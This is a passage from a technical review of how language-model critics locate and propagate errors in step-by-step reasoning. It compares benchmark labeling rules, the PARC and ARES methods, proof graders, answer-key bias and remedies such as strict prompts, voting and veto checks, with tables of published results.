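| 1. 6 trays with 15 rolls on each | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
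| 2. 6 × 15 = 80 | wrong | first error | wrong | native error | wrong | wrong |
| 3. 80 − 70 = 10, so 10 rolls are left | correct calculation, false claim | no label | discarded | inherited error | wrong | wrong |
| 4. Open from 7 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon | correct | no label | discarded | correct | correct | correct |
| 5. Open for 9 hours | correct | no label | discarded | correct | correct | correct |

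The choice of rule also changes the verdict on Critic B, which rejected steps 2 to 5, and Critic C, which rejected only steps 2 and 3.

| Rule | Correct steps that Critic B rejects | Correct steps that Critic C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| In isolation, checking only calculations | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 |
| First error only, or discard after it | none | none |
| PERL, Hard2Verify or AudioProcessBench | 4 and 5 | none |

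Critic B is faultless on ProcessBench and exaggerates under every rule that labels the later steps. Critic C is faultless on Hard2Verify but exaggerates if the rule only asks whether each calculation is right. (PERL asks for more than a rejection, because the critic also has to recognize that the error in step 3 is inherited.)

Rejecting steps 4 and 5 is therefore much better evidence of exaggeration than rejecting step 3. Steps 4 and 5 are not wrong under any of these rules, while the verdict on step 3 may only show that the critic and the annotators applied different rules.

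### Where does an error begin?

All of these rules start from an initial error, and people can also disagree about where that error is. Omissions are the hardest cases, and Pandit and colleagues settled them by convention. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, annotators mark its last step as wrong. If the omission is in the proof of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it.

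One of their examples is a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately. For the positive numbers, it covers only the integers. The annotator marks the step that draws the conclusion for positive numbers as the first error. A critic could reasonably say the error began earlier, when the argument narrowed to integers, but it would get no credit for finding the first error.

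Blaming the last step can also be a sign of a careless critic. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B write critiques with a correct reference solution to consult, then trained the model on them. In some critiques, the model approved every step but the last, which it rejected because the final answer didn't match the reference. To filter out poor critiques, the researchers had the model correct each solution and kept the critique only if the model then found no errors in the corrected version.

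This filter tests only the correction, so a critique that blames a step too early can still pass, because the model rewrites everything from that point on. A critique that blames a step too late is more likely to fail, because the correction keeps the real error. In a small training run, leaving out the filter lowered the score for finding the first error by 3.0 points, from 40.2 to 37.2, but lowered the accuracy of the corrected solutions by only 0.8 points. Fixing a solution and locating its error are therefore partly separate skills.

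The results on Hard2Verify give a rough idea of how often even good critics disagree with annotators about where the first error is. The published rates imply the counts below. Each critic judged every step, and the first step it rejected is treated as its answer.

| Critic | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First rejected step matches the annotators | First rejected step differs |
|---|---|---|---|
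| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 41 (28%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 45 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 62 (43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 55 (59%) |

A mismatch can mean that the critic rejected a correct step before the original error, that it missed that error and caught a later one, or that the error's location was open to dispute. If disputable locations affected all four critics about equally, they could hardly explain more than GPT-5's 28% mismatch rate, and most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches would be real mistakes by the critic.

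Benchmarks may understate how disputable the location of the first error is, because researchers often remove the hardest cases. For AudioProcessBench, two language models labeled the steps first. On a sample where both models agreed, two people agreed on which steps were wrong more than 95% of the time and on the type of error more than 85% of the time. When the models disagreed, up to three people reviewed the reasoning, and the researchers dropped it if all three came to different conclusions. The models were also told to prefer "correct" when uncertain about the audio, which could place the first error too late.

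### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Finding the first error is often enough to repair an answer. Tang and colleagues have their critic stop at that error, keep the steps before it and rewrite the rest. In the bakery solution, this rewrites steps 4 and 5 unnecessarily. That hardly matters with five steps, but a long solution may contain many sound steps after an error, and each rewrite could introduce new mistakes. Labels like those in PERL would let the model keep the sound steps. Judging steps in isolation is a poor guide to repairs, because correcting only step 2 would leave step 3 subtracting 70 from 80.

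Rewarding steps in training requires deciding which step to blame for an error. Suppose a model gains one point for each correct step and loses one for each wrong step. The bakery solution would earn 3 points if each step is judged only on its own calculation, 1 point under the rule in Hard2Verify, and 0 points if everything after the first error is discarded. The Hard2Verify rule penalizes the model twice for one multiplication mistake, and would penalize it again for every further step that used the result. But if valid work on a false premise earns full reward, the model can collect points by adding more steps after an error.

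A separate label for inherited errors could solve this problem, because those steps could score zero. The bakery solution would then earn 2 points. Whether this would train better models is unknown, because Mukherjee and colleagues used their labels to test critics, not to calculate rewards. The AudioProcessBench rule would be harder to use for rewarding steps as a model writes them, because some labels can't be assigned until the solution is complete.

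To certify a conclusion, a critic only needs to check whether anything the conclusion depends on is false. The bakery solution supports "9 hours" but not "10 rolls", and only a rule that follows dependencies can tell them apart. Whether to tolerate mistakes that don't affect the conclusion depends on what the certificate is for. Someone who only needs the opening hours can ignore a false remark about half a day, but such a mistake isn't acceptable in a competition proof.

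A rule based on dependencies will also reject some true statements. For example, it will reject the claim that the bakery baked more rolls than it sold if the model derived that claim from the wrong total. This is the right result for certification, because the argument as written doesn't establish the claim.

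## Do critics overestimate or underestimate how far an error spreads?

Wu and colleagues found that critics of visual reasoning reject too many of the steps that follow an error. Two text-only studies from 2025 seem to have found the opposite. In one, Mukherjee and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B recognized only 12% of the inherited errors in solutions to grade-school problems, and GPT-4o 13.2%.

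Both findings could be true. A critic overestimates how far an error spreads if it rejects later steps that don't depend on the error, and underestimates it if it approves later steps that do. In the bakery solution, rejecting the opening hours would be an overestimate, and approving "10 rolls are left" would be an underestimate. A critic that largely ignores which steps depend on which could make both mistakes in the same solution.

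### How PARC follows an error through a solution

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC). It turns a solution into a graph, with an arrow to each step from each of its premises. If $s_i$ is a step and $P_i$ is its set of premises, the requirement that the premises be the smallest sufficient set becomes two conditions:

$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1, \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

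Here $F$ is 1 if one can verify the step from the given information and 0 otherwise. The question can also be a premise. The premises of "10 rolls are left" are the question, which gives the 70 rolls sold, and step 2, which gives the 80 rolls baked.

One can ask a language model for all the premises of a step at once, or ask about each earlier step separately. On correct grade-school solutions, asking separately raised the share of actual premises that GPT-4o found from 94% to 99%. But the share of listed premises that were actual premises fell from 89% to 75%, because the model often included steps that mattered only indirectly. Asking separately also takes many more model calls.

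The model is instructed to assume that a step's premises are correct when it checks the step, so it doesn't look for inherited errors. A program finds those afterward by following the arrows from the steps that failed.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to competition mathematics. PERL contains 607 of the resulting solutions:

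- 203 solutions reach the right answer.
- 214 solutions reach a wrong answer through the model's own mistakes.
- 190 solutions contain an error that GPT-4o inserted into correct reasoning. It also changed the later steps to match.

OpenAI's o1-preview labeled 2,134 steps as correct, 764 as native errors, and 741 as inherited errors. A critic that overlooks inherited errors would therefore miss about half of the wrong steps.

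### What happened to the inherited errors?

For comparison, each model also judged the steps without PARC. It saw the question, all the earlier steps and the step to judge, and had to label that step correct, a mathematical error, a logical inconsistency or an accumulation error (an inherited error). The table shows the share of steps each model labeled correctly in the naturally flawed grade-school solutions. Mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies count together as native errors.

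| Critic | Context for each step | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises it found itself | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises from o1-preview | 90.2% | 75.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | premises it found itself | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
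| GPT-4o | premises from o1-preview | 96.8% | 60.0% | 41.8% |

PARC greatly increased the share of inherited errors found. With PARC, a program determines how far an error spreads, so the increase doesn't mean that the models got better at judging this themselves. The main remaining risk is that the model misses the original error, in which case every step built on it also passes.

The low figures without PARC are also ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues report how many inherited errors each model labeled correctly, but they don't break down how the models labeled the rest, in either the main text or the appendix. If GPT-4o labeled the rest correct, it approved almost seven out of every eight inherited errors and severely underestimated how far errors spread. If it labeled them native errors, it rejected every inherited error but gave the wrong reason for most of them.

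The instructions for the comparison make both outcomes plausible. They classify "a wrong value of a variable" as a logical inconsistency and "wrong intermediate results" as an accumulation error. Step 3 of the bakery solution, which subtracts 70 from the wrong total, fits both descriptions. But the model is also told to judge whether the current step is valid and to mark it "correct" unless it finds a specific error. A model that followed these instructions closely could approve step 3 because its subtraction is right.

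For at least some of the missed errors, the critic did approve the faulty step. In one published example, a critic that could see all earlier steps missed both a miscalculation and the step that inherited it. The frequency of such cases is unknown, but counting how many inherited errors the models rejected under any label would reveal it, and the existing outputs should be enough for that.

### Signs of exaggeration in the same data

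Without PARC, GPT-4o rejected 4.3% of the correct steps in flawed solutions, compared with 1.7% in correct solutions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 3.2% and 1.4%. Both models still approved about 96% of the correct steps in flawed solutions, so they didn't reject everything after an error.

VISCO would lead one to expect this direction, but there are other possible explanations. The flawed solutions may come from harder questions, or o1-preview may have overlooked some real errors in them. The published figures also combine correct steps before and after an error. If only a fifth of the correct steps came after an error, and GPT-4o's rejections were all among those steps, it would have rejected about 21% of them. The data therefore rule out wholesale rejection of correct steps after an error, but not a moderate exaggeration of how far the error spreads.

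PARC itself can exaggerate the spread of errors. If the model wrongly rejects one step, the program also rejects every step that depends on it. Suppose a correct solution has seven steps, each depending on the one before, and the model wrongly rejects 5% of steps at random. Step $k$ passes only if the model approves it and every earlier step, which has probability $0.95^k$. On average, PARC would reject about 18% of the steps. The solutions in PERL are fairly close to this pattern, since they average 7.3 steps and their longest chain of dependent steps averages about six.

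Accuracy on correct solutions fell most for competition problems. On these problems, PARC reduced the share of steps that GPT-4o labeled correctly from 98.6% to 91.8%. The share fell from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A weak critic with PARC is therefore a poor way to identify the sound parts of a solution.

Listing too many premises may add to the problem. When the two models used premises they had identified themselves instead of those from o1-preview, they caught slightly more inherited errors but approved fewer correct steps. Unnecessary premises would have this effect, but the differences are too small to be sure.

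### ARES: averaging over what to trust

In PARC, one yes-or-no verdict can decide the fate of many later steps. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose a method that allows for doubt about each step. They call it Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES). It works as follows:

1. Start with the facts in the question and include each one with a set probability, 95% in the main experiments.
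2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the included facts support the first step. The model chooses one of seven answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which stand for probabilities from 1 to 0.
3. Add the step to the trusted claims with that probability. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Judge the next step using only the claims that are trusted in this run, then add it or leave it out in the same way. Continue to the end of the solution.
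5. Repeat the whole run $N$ times. The score of a step is the average probability it received:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k^{(i)}$$

A step counts as wrong if its score is below a cutoff, which You and colleagues chose using labeled examples.

Suppose the model rates the false multiplication in the bakery solution "unlikely", which stands for a probability of 0.2. About a fifth of the runs will then include the claim that the bakery baked 80 rolls as true. In those runs, the step "80 − 70 = 10, so 10 rolls are left" has full support and gets a probability of 1. In the other runs, nothing supports the 80, so the step gets 0. Its overall score is therefore about 0.2, as low as that of the error it depends on. The steps about opening hours don't depend on the 80 rolls, so their scores stay high.

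An exact average would require going through every combination of trusted and untrusted claims. With five facts in the question and nine earlier steps, there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations for the tenth step alone. Sampling is far cheaper, and a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. For any single step, the chance that the estimated score is off by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $m$ steps, the chance that any of the scores is that far off is at most $m$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, one needs

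$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{5.99}{0.02} \approx 300$$

You et al. give 265 for the same case because they use 90% confidence. Longer solutions need only slightly more runs (335 for 20 steps at 95% confidence), but halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

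The published formula for the probability of a starting set of facts appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies $p_i^{\alpha_i}(1-p_i)^{\alpha_i}$ over all facts, where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the set includes fact $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The second exponent should be $1-\alpha_i$, because the printed version always gives leaving out a fact a probability of 1. The published algorithm draws the facts correctly, so the misprint shouldn't affect the results.

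The guarantee ensures only that the score is close to the average the same language model would give over unlimited runs. If the model consistently misjudges an error, the ARES score will be close to that average but still wrong.

In practice, ARES needs fewer calls than the formula implies because runs often repeat the same judgment and can reuse the answer. In experiments by You et al., it needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number. Allowing a larger sampling error made little difference on synthetic tasks, where 17 runs gave about the same results as 265, but it lowered the score on real mathematics solutions from 64.0 to 59.5.

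### Long synthetic chains and ordinary solutions

You et al. created ClaimTrees, a set of artificial derivations in which errors are certain to spread. Each question lists rules such as "from AZ one can derive DG", and each step applies one rule to the result of the step before. They leave out one rule, so the step that uses it has no support, and neither do the steps after it.

The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. The plain judge receives the whole derivation and gives a verdict on every step. The other comparison method checks whether each step follows from all the claims before it. The score is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

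| Length of chain | ARES, keeping all facts from the question | Plain judge | Each step from all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 |

These results are better evidence of underestimation than those from PARC, because critics only judge whether each step is sound and can't lose points for rejecting an inherited error but misclassifying it. In a published example, the plain judge rejects the step that uses the missing rule but approves the next step, which applies a real rule to the unsupported result.

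Still, that approval is a mistake only if an inherited error counts as wrong. Under a rule that judges each step in isolation, as in VISCO, both verdicts would be correct. The approvals from the method in the last column are even easier to defend, because it checks whether a step follows from the earlier claims, including the false one, and the step does. Its low scores mostly show that this check is unsuited to finding inherited errors.

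A variation on the task tests for overestimation. You et al. added unsupported steps that no later step depended on. The plain judge scored between 96.7 and 100 on these derivations, so it is unlikely to have rejected many valid steps because of an unrelated error. This is the most direct evidence against exaggerated error propagation in text, at least where valid steps came after the added ones. But checking such a step requires little more than looking up a rule in a list, while reading a chart or a geometry proof leaves much more room for doubt.

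ARES was less useful on ordinary mathematics. The comparison below uses PRMBench, which contains mathematics solutions and altered versions of them, and DeltaBench, which contains long chains of thought.

| Benchmark | Language model | ARES | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 38.1 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 49.4 |

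You et al. claim that ARES gets the best score on both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but the plain judge scored slightly higher on PRMBench. ARES's large lead over the plain judge on DeltaBench may partly reflect a formatting problem, because the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of verdicts. Asking GPT-4o-mini whether each step followed from all earlier claims scored 69.9 on DeltaBench, almost as high as ARES.

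The gains are probably small because these benchmarks contain few labeled inherited errors. As You and colleagues point out, errors spread only to a limited extent in naturally occurring data, and annotators don't always mark the affected steps. ARES also can't improve on a language model that misjudges the individual steps.

Another test suggests that plain judges do miss inherited errors in ordinary mathematics. ARES and a plain judge each had to choose between a correct PRMBench solution and its altered version, using only the score of the final step. ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and the plain judge 25%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so probably the judge often gave both final steps the same score and ties counted as failures. If so, it often failed to lower the score of a conclusion that relied on an earlier error. The gap was smaller when the choice was based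 on the average score of all steps (73% for ARES and 57% for the judge).

### Proof graders make both mistakes

Proof graders must decide how many points to deduct for an error. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 proofs by language models on a scale from 0 to 7. They then developed ProofGrader, an automatic grader that runs OpenAI's o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines the marks.

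To see where it went wrong, they inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts by two points or more. Marks were too low about as often as they were too high. The low marks often came from penalizing an early misstep in a proof that was otherwise correct, or from counting a single flaw twice. In both cases, an error lowers the mark more than it should, much as in exaggerated error propagation.

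Some of the high marks came from the opposite mistake, because ProofGrader sometimes treated a broken reduction as a minor gap in the justification. A reduction replaces the original problem with a simpler one, so if it fails, the rest of the argument no longer proves the original claim. The same grader can therefore both overestimate and underestimate how far an error spreads.

Deducting points for every step that Hard2Verify's rule marks as wrong double-counts flaws and makes the total too low, even when all the grader's verdicts are right.

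Marking schemes help because they set in advance how much an error should lower the grade. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the scheme limits a proof with a flawed lemma to 5 points and deducts 1 point for a minor gap. With the reference solution and marking scheme, a single run of o3 was off by 0.96 points on average, compared with 1.68 without either. Without them, o3 gave the weakest proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too many, and gave the best proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with them. A grader that can't tell how much of a proof an error invalidates may give it a middling mark.

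These failures involve marks for whole answers rather than judgments of individual steps, and Ma and colleagues don't report how many come from each cause. Still, the failures show that critics can also overestimate the effect of an error when the question isn't about a picture.

### Does the final answer drive the verdicts on the steps?

Critics might reject later steps because they have already decided that the final answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers used labels from physicists and language models to determine the first false step in each flawed solution. Eight critics then looked for these naturally occurring errors.

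In one condition, the critics saw a solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. At each step, they had to decide whether it introduced the first error, on the assumption that the earlier steps had already been checked.

| Measure, averaged over the eight critics | Whole solution visible | Later steps hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| Flawed solutions with the first error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |
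| Flawed solutions with no error reported | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Critics did slightly worse when the end of a solution was hidden, which suggests that seeing it wasn't mainly misleading them. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the comparison changes several things at once. The critics had to judge every step separately, for example, and a single false alarm was enough to reject a correct solution. The labels also stop at the first false step, so the experiment can't show whether critics reject too many of the steps after it.

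In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers gave seven of the critics 50 solutions with no known errors and told them, for each one, that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions that the critics rejected rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, rather than the conclusion. All seven critics became more likely to reject, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the two that were by far the best at judging solutions without an answer key.

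A critic that believes an answer is wrong will therefore often find fault with sound steps. This supports the whole-answer explanation of the pattern in VISCO. VISCO's critics had no answer key, but a critic could work out its own answer, notice that it differed from the one given, and look for errors to explain the difference. Yeadon and colleagues asked only for the first error, so whether this leads to one unfounded rejection or several is unknown.

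Conversely, critics rejected far fewer flawed solutions when the researchers presented each solution's own wrong answer as correct than when they gave no answer. In 177 cases, a critic without an answer key had identified the exact location of the first error. In 98 of these, the same critic approved the solution when it was told the wrong answer was correct. Reliance on the final answer could thus contribute to both overestimates and underestimates of how far an error spreads, depending on whether the critic treats the answer as correct.

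### What could explain the conflicting results?

Different labeling rules explain at least part of the conflict. If a critic rejects step 3 of the bakery solution as a logical inconsistency, the verdict counts as exaggeration under a rule that checks only the calculation, but as a missed inherited error in PERL. The same critic, giving the same verdicts, could therefore appear to overestimate the spread of errors in one study and underestimate it in the other.

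The rule could also explain a high odds ratio in VISCO. In the invented example earlier, the critic rejected 25 more steps after an error than the annotators did. If those steps relied on the error and the annotators had also counted them as wrong, the two ratios would be equal and the critic would no longer appear to exaggerate how far the error spread.

The labels can't explain what Wu and colleagues found when they inserted errors, because the critics themselves rejected more of the later steps. However, some of those steps may have depended on the error.

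Pictures alone are a less convincing explanation. A critic that detects one misread value in a chart may plausibly treat the other readings as unreliable, which are harder to check than a sum. But no study has given a critic the same reasoning once with a picture and once with a text description of the picture. The proof grader also penalized early missteps too heavily, even though the proofs had no pictures.

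Whether errors are natural or inserted doesn't explain the differing results either. Wu and colleagues found signs of overestimation with both kinds, while signs of underestimation appeared with natural errors in PERL and deliberately broken derivations in ClaimTrees. But tests with inserted errors can make critics look better than they are. With the earlier steps in view, GPT-4o labeled 75% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with inserted errors and only 54% in naturally flawed ones.

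How researchers insert an error can also change the result. If they leave the later steps unchanged, those steps may contradict the altered one, which gives a critic a good reason to be suspicious. The adjusted solutions in PERL avoid this problem.

Whether a critic judges the steps together or separately may also matter. In VISCO, a critic returns its verdicts on all the steps together, so it may have written "false" for step 2 just before it judges step 3, and may repeat that verdict. In the comparison condition of Mukherjee and colleagues, the critic judges each step in a separate request and never sees its earlier verdicts. Judging the steps together could make VISCO's rejections cluster more, but it can't fully explain the clustering, because the plain judge in ClaimTrees also judged all the steps together and could still reject one step and approve the next.

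Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-4o was a critic in both VISCO and PERL. All of this evidence comes from models of 2024 and early 2025, except for the physics study and o3 as a proof grader. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models reject later steps that depend on an error and, separately, later steps that don't.

### An experiment that could decide

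A decisive experiment would start with correct solutions with separate lines of reasoning, as in the bakery problem, and insert an error into one line. It would then compare each critic's verdicts with and without the error on three groups of steps: those before the error, later steps that don't depend on it, and later steps that do. The dependent steps should carry the wrong result forward so that they don't contradict the error.

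The possible faults predict different changes:

| What the critic does | Steps before the error | Later independent steps | Later dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the spread correctly | no change | no change | rejects |
| Overestimates the spread | no change | rejects more | rejects |
| Underestimates the spread | no change | no change | approves |
| Pays little attention to dependence | no change | rejects more | approves many |
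| Distrusts the whole answer | rejects more | rejects more | rejects |

The critics' instructions would have to state that a step is wrong if it relies on a false premise. The critic should also label each rejection to show whether the mistake is in the step itself or comes from an earlier one. The researchers could then count rejections without being misled by the names of the errors, which is the problem with the PERL results.

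Three variations would test the remaining explanations. Telling critics to judge each step of the same solutions in isolation would show how much the results depend on the rule. Giving half of the critics a picture and the other half an equivalent text description would isolate the effect of images. Asking for all verdicts in one reply, and then in separate requests, would show whether a critic's earlier rejections influence its later ones. Checking that the results aren't specific to inserted errors would still require a set of natural errors with labeled premises.

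The experiment doesn't have to be large. Suppose critics reject 5% of the independent later steps without the error and 10% with it. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting that difference takes about 435 such steps in each condition, or more if verdicts within the same solution are positively correlated.

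## What makes a critic more willing to reject, and at what cost?

A remedy for reluctance may make a critic better at telling flawed work from correct work, or it may only make the critic stricter, so that it also rejects more correct work. Comparing how often the critic rejects flawed work and accepts correct work, before and after the remedy, usually shows which has happened, but not every study reports both rates.

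### LookBack: checking each claim against the picture

Wu and colleagues designed LookBack for the critics in VISCO, which often approved steps that misread the picture. The critic works in three stages:

1. It turns the claims in each step into questions. For example, a step might claim that a cat has a toilet right behind it and isn't turning away. This becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" and "Is the cat turning away from the toilet?" The original question joins the list.
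2. It answers each question from the picture, without seeing the reasoning.
3. It judges the steps and the final answer with all of these questions and answers in view. If it has answered that the cat is turning away, it should reject the step.

Hiding the reasoning in stage 2 should help, since critics are more lenient when shown a plausible explanation. But the questions still repeat the claims, and vision-language models tend to answer "yes" too often. LookBack also uses the same model throughout, so a model that misreads the picture once may misread it again.

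VISCore, the combined score for answers, steps and explanations, rose for all four models tested:

| Critic | VISCore | Reasoning tasks | Perception tasks | Judged "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 23.3 → 30.7 | 28.2 → 31.5 | 14.7 → 29.5 | 13.7% → 32.0% |
| InternVL2-26B | 25.2 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 39.6 | 15.0 → 37.2 | 11.1% → 31.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 → 55.5 | 48.7 → 61.1 | 39.3 → 47.4 | 24.2% → 33.6% |
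| GPT-4o | 52.2 → 57.7 | 55.7 → 60.0 | 46.8 → 54.2 | 24.1% → 33.2% |

The average gain was 13.4 points on perception tasks and 7.1 on reasoning tasks, although Gemini gained more on reasoning.

With LookBack, all four critics gave the verdict "incorrect" too often. The excess is one to three percentage points if the figures refer to answers, 30.5% of which are wrong, or seven to ten if they refer to steps, 24.0% of which are wrong. They probably refer to answers, because Wu and colleagues say that every model originally gave that verdict less often than the annotators, which wouldn't be true of GPT-4o if the figures referred to steps.

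Wu and colleagues don't give acceptance and rejection rates for LookBack, but one can estimate how much the scores would have risen if the critics had only become stricter. This involves deriving each critic's original sensitivity from its published scores, moving the threshold until the critic rejects as often as it did with LookBack, and calculating the new F1 for answers.

| Critic | Expected rise in answer-level F1 from a stricter threshold alone | Actual rise in VISCore |
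|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 38% | 32% |
| InternVL2-26B | 49% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% |

A stricter threshold could account for most or all of the improvement in the two InternVL2 models, which had rejected very little before. Gemini improved far more than a stricter threshold alone would produce, so LookBack probably made it better at spotting errors, and GPT-4o may have improved a little in the same way. The comparison is rough because VISCore also depends on the explanations, and a stricter critic doesn't necessarily explain errors better.

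Wu and colleagues found two typical failures of LookBack. It helps less with reasoning errors, because checking single facts against the picture often doesn't reveal them. The questions can also lose their context. In a task with four pictures, a step about a blue car in the first picture led to a question about "the blue car", with no mention of which picture.

Wu and colleagues didn't repeat their odds-ratio analysis with LookBack, so we don't know whether it reduces exaggerated error propagation. LookBack also needs many more requests than an ordinary critic, which makes only one. For an answer with four steps and two questions per step, the published algorithm makes 14 requests, with 4 to write the questions, 9 to answer them and 1 to judge the answer.

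### Stricter prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the critic to be strict. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard ProcessBench prompt, which asks for the first wrong paragraph, with one that tells the critic to recalculate, reflect and "Be as critical as possible." The stricter prompt didn't help on Hard2Verify, so they used another one there that describes the critic as a "strict, reliable math grader".

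The table also includes majority votes, in which the critic checks a solution several times and the most common verdict wins. The ProcessBench rates are averages over its four sets of problems. A rejection counts only if the critic identifies the first wrong step.

| Critic and benchmark | Method | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected at the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | standard prompt | 85.5% | 12.0% |
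| | strict prompt | 60.5% | 16.0% |
| | strict prompt, vote of 4 | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | standard prompt | 82.2% | 55.2% |
| | strict prompt | 83.2% | 60.6% |
| | strict prompt, vote of 4 | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | standard prompt | 94.0% | 12.8% |
| | strict prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% |
| | strict prompt, vote of 8 | 92.1% | 18.8% |

On ProcessBench, the strict prompt made Qwen3-8B better at finding errors without making it reject more correct solutions. The instruction to recalculate may explain more of this improvement than the instruction to be critical, since the checks also used about 27% more computation. Qwen3-1.7B gained only 4 points in rejection and lost 25 in acceptance. Its F1 still rose from 20.9 to 25.1, because F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates and gives more weight to the lower one.

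On Hard2Verify, the strict prompt helped Qwen3-8B locate about eight more of the 158 errors but made it reject six or seven more of the 42 correct solutions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a rejected correct solution.

A prompt can also make a critic stricter by accident. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had language models judge whether programs met their requirements. When the prompt also asked them to justify the verdict and propose a fix, they often rejected correct programs. Being asked for a fix may lead a model to assume that the program has a fault. The study proposes a filter that uses the fix as evidence by comparing how the original and patched programs behave. This works only for work that can be run.

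### Repeated checks: vote or veto

In the table above, voting mostly made critics accept more correct work. It also raised Qwen3-8B's rejection rate on ProcessBench by about 3 to 5 points, depending on the set of problems, but barely changed it on Hard2Verify.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a critic notices a certain error in 30% of its checks and wrongly objects to a correct solution in 10% of them. If five checks are independent, the alternatives compare as follows:

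| Method | Flawed solution rejected | Correct solution accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 90% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 99% |
| Reject if any of five objects | 83% | 59% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever the critic does more than half the time. It discards occasional false alarms, along with real errors that the critic catches only occasionally. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B found more than half of the errors in a single check, so a vote could help, but on Hard2Verify it found fewer than a fifth.

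*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* therefore proposes the veto in the last row, which rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw. In its experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while the veto improved steadily with more checks. The study tests three versions:

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
- The vertical version splits the proof into short blocks of lines and tells the critic to concentrate on one block in each check.
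- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it doesn't waste detailed checks on proofs with obvious flaws.

The progressive version generally performed best for the compute it used. With three rounds, it checks a proof at most seven times (1 + 2 + 4). On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems, it raised GPT-5-mini's rejection rate on flawed proofs from about 66% (calculated from the published acceptance rate and F1) to 81.6%. The acceptance rate on correct proofs fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

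These rates correspond to sensitivity rising slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.9, and the criterion moving from −0.5 to −0.1. The veto therefore mostly corrected a lenient threshold. That is still useful, but there is less reason to expect the veto to help a critic that can't recognize the errors.

Some of the apparent loss in acceptance may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. The researchers reviewed a sample of proofs that critics had rejected although the benchmark called them correct:

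| Critic | Real critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

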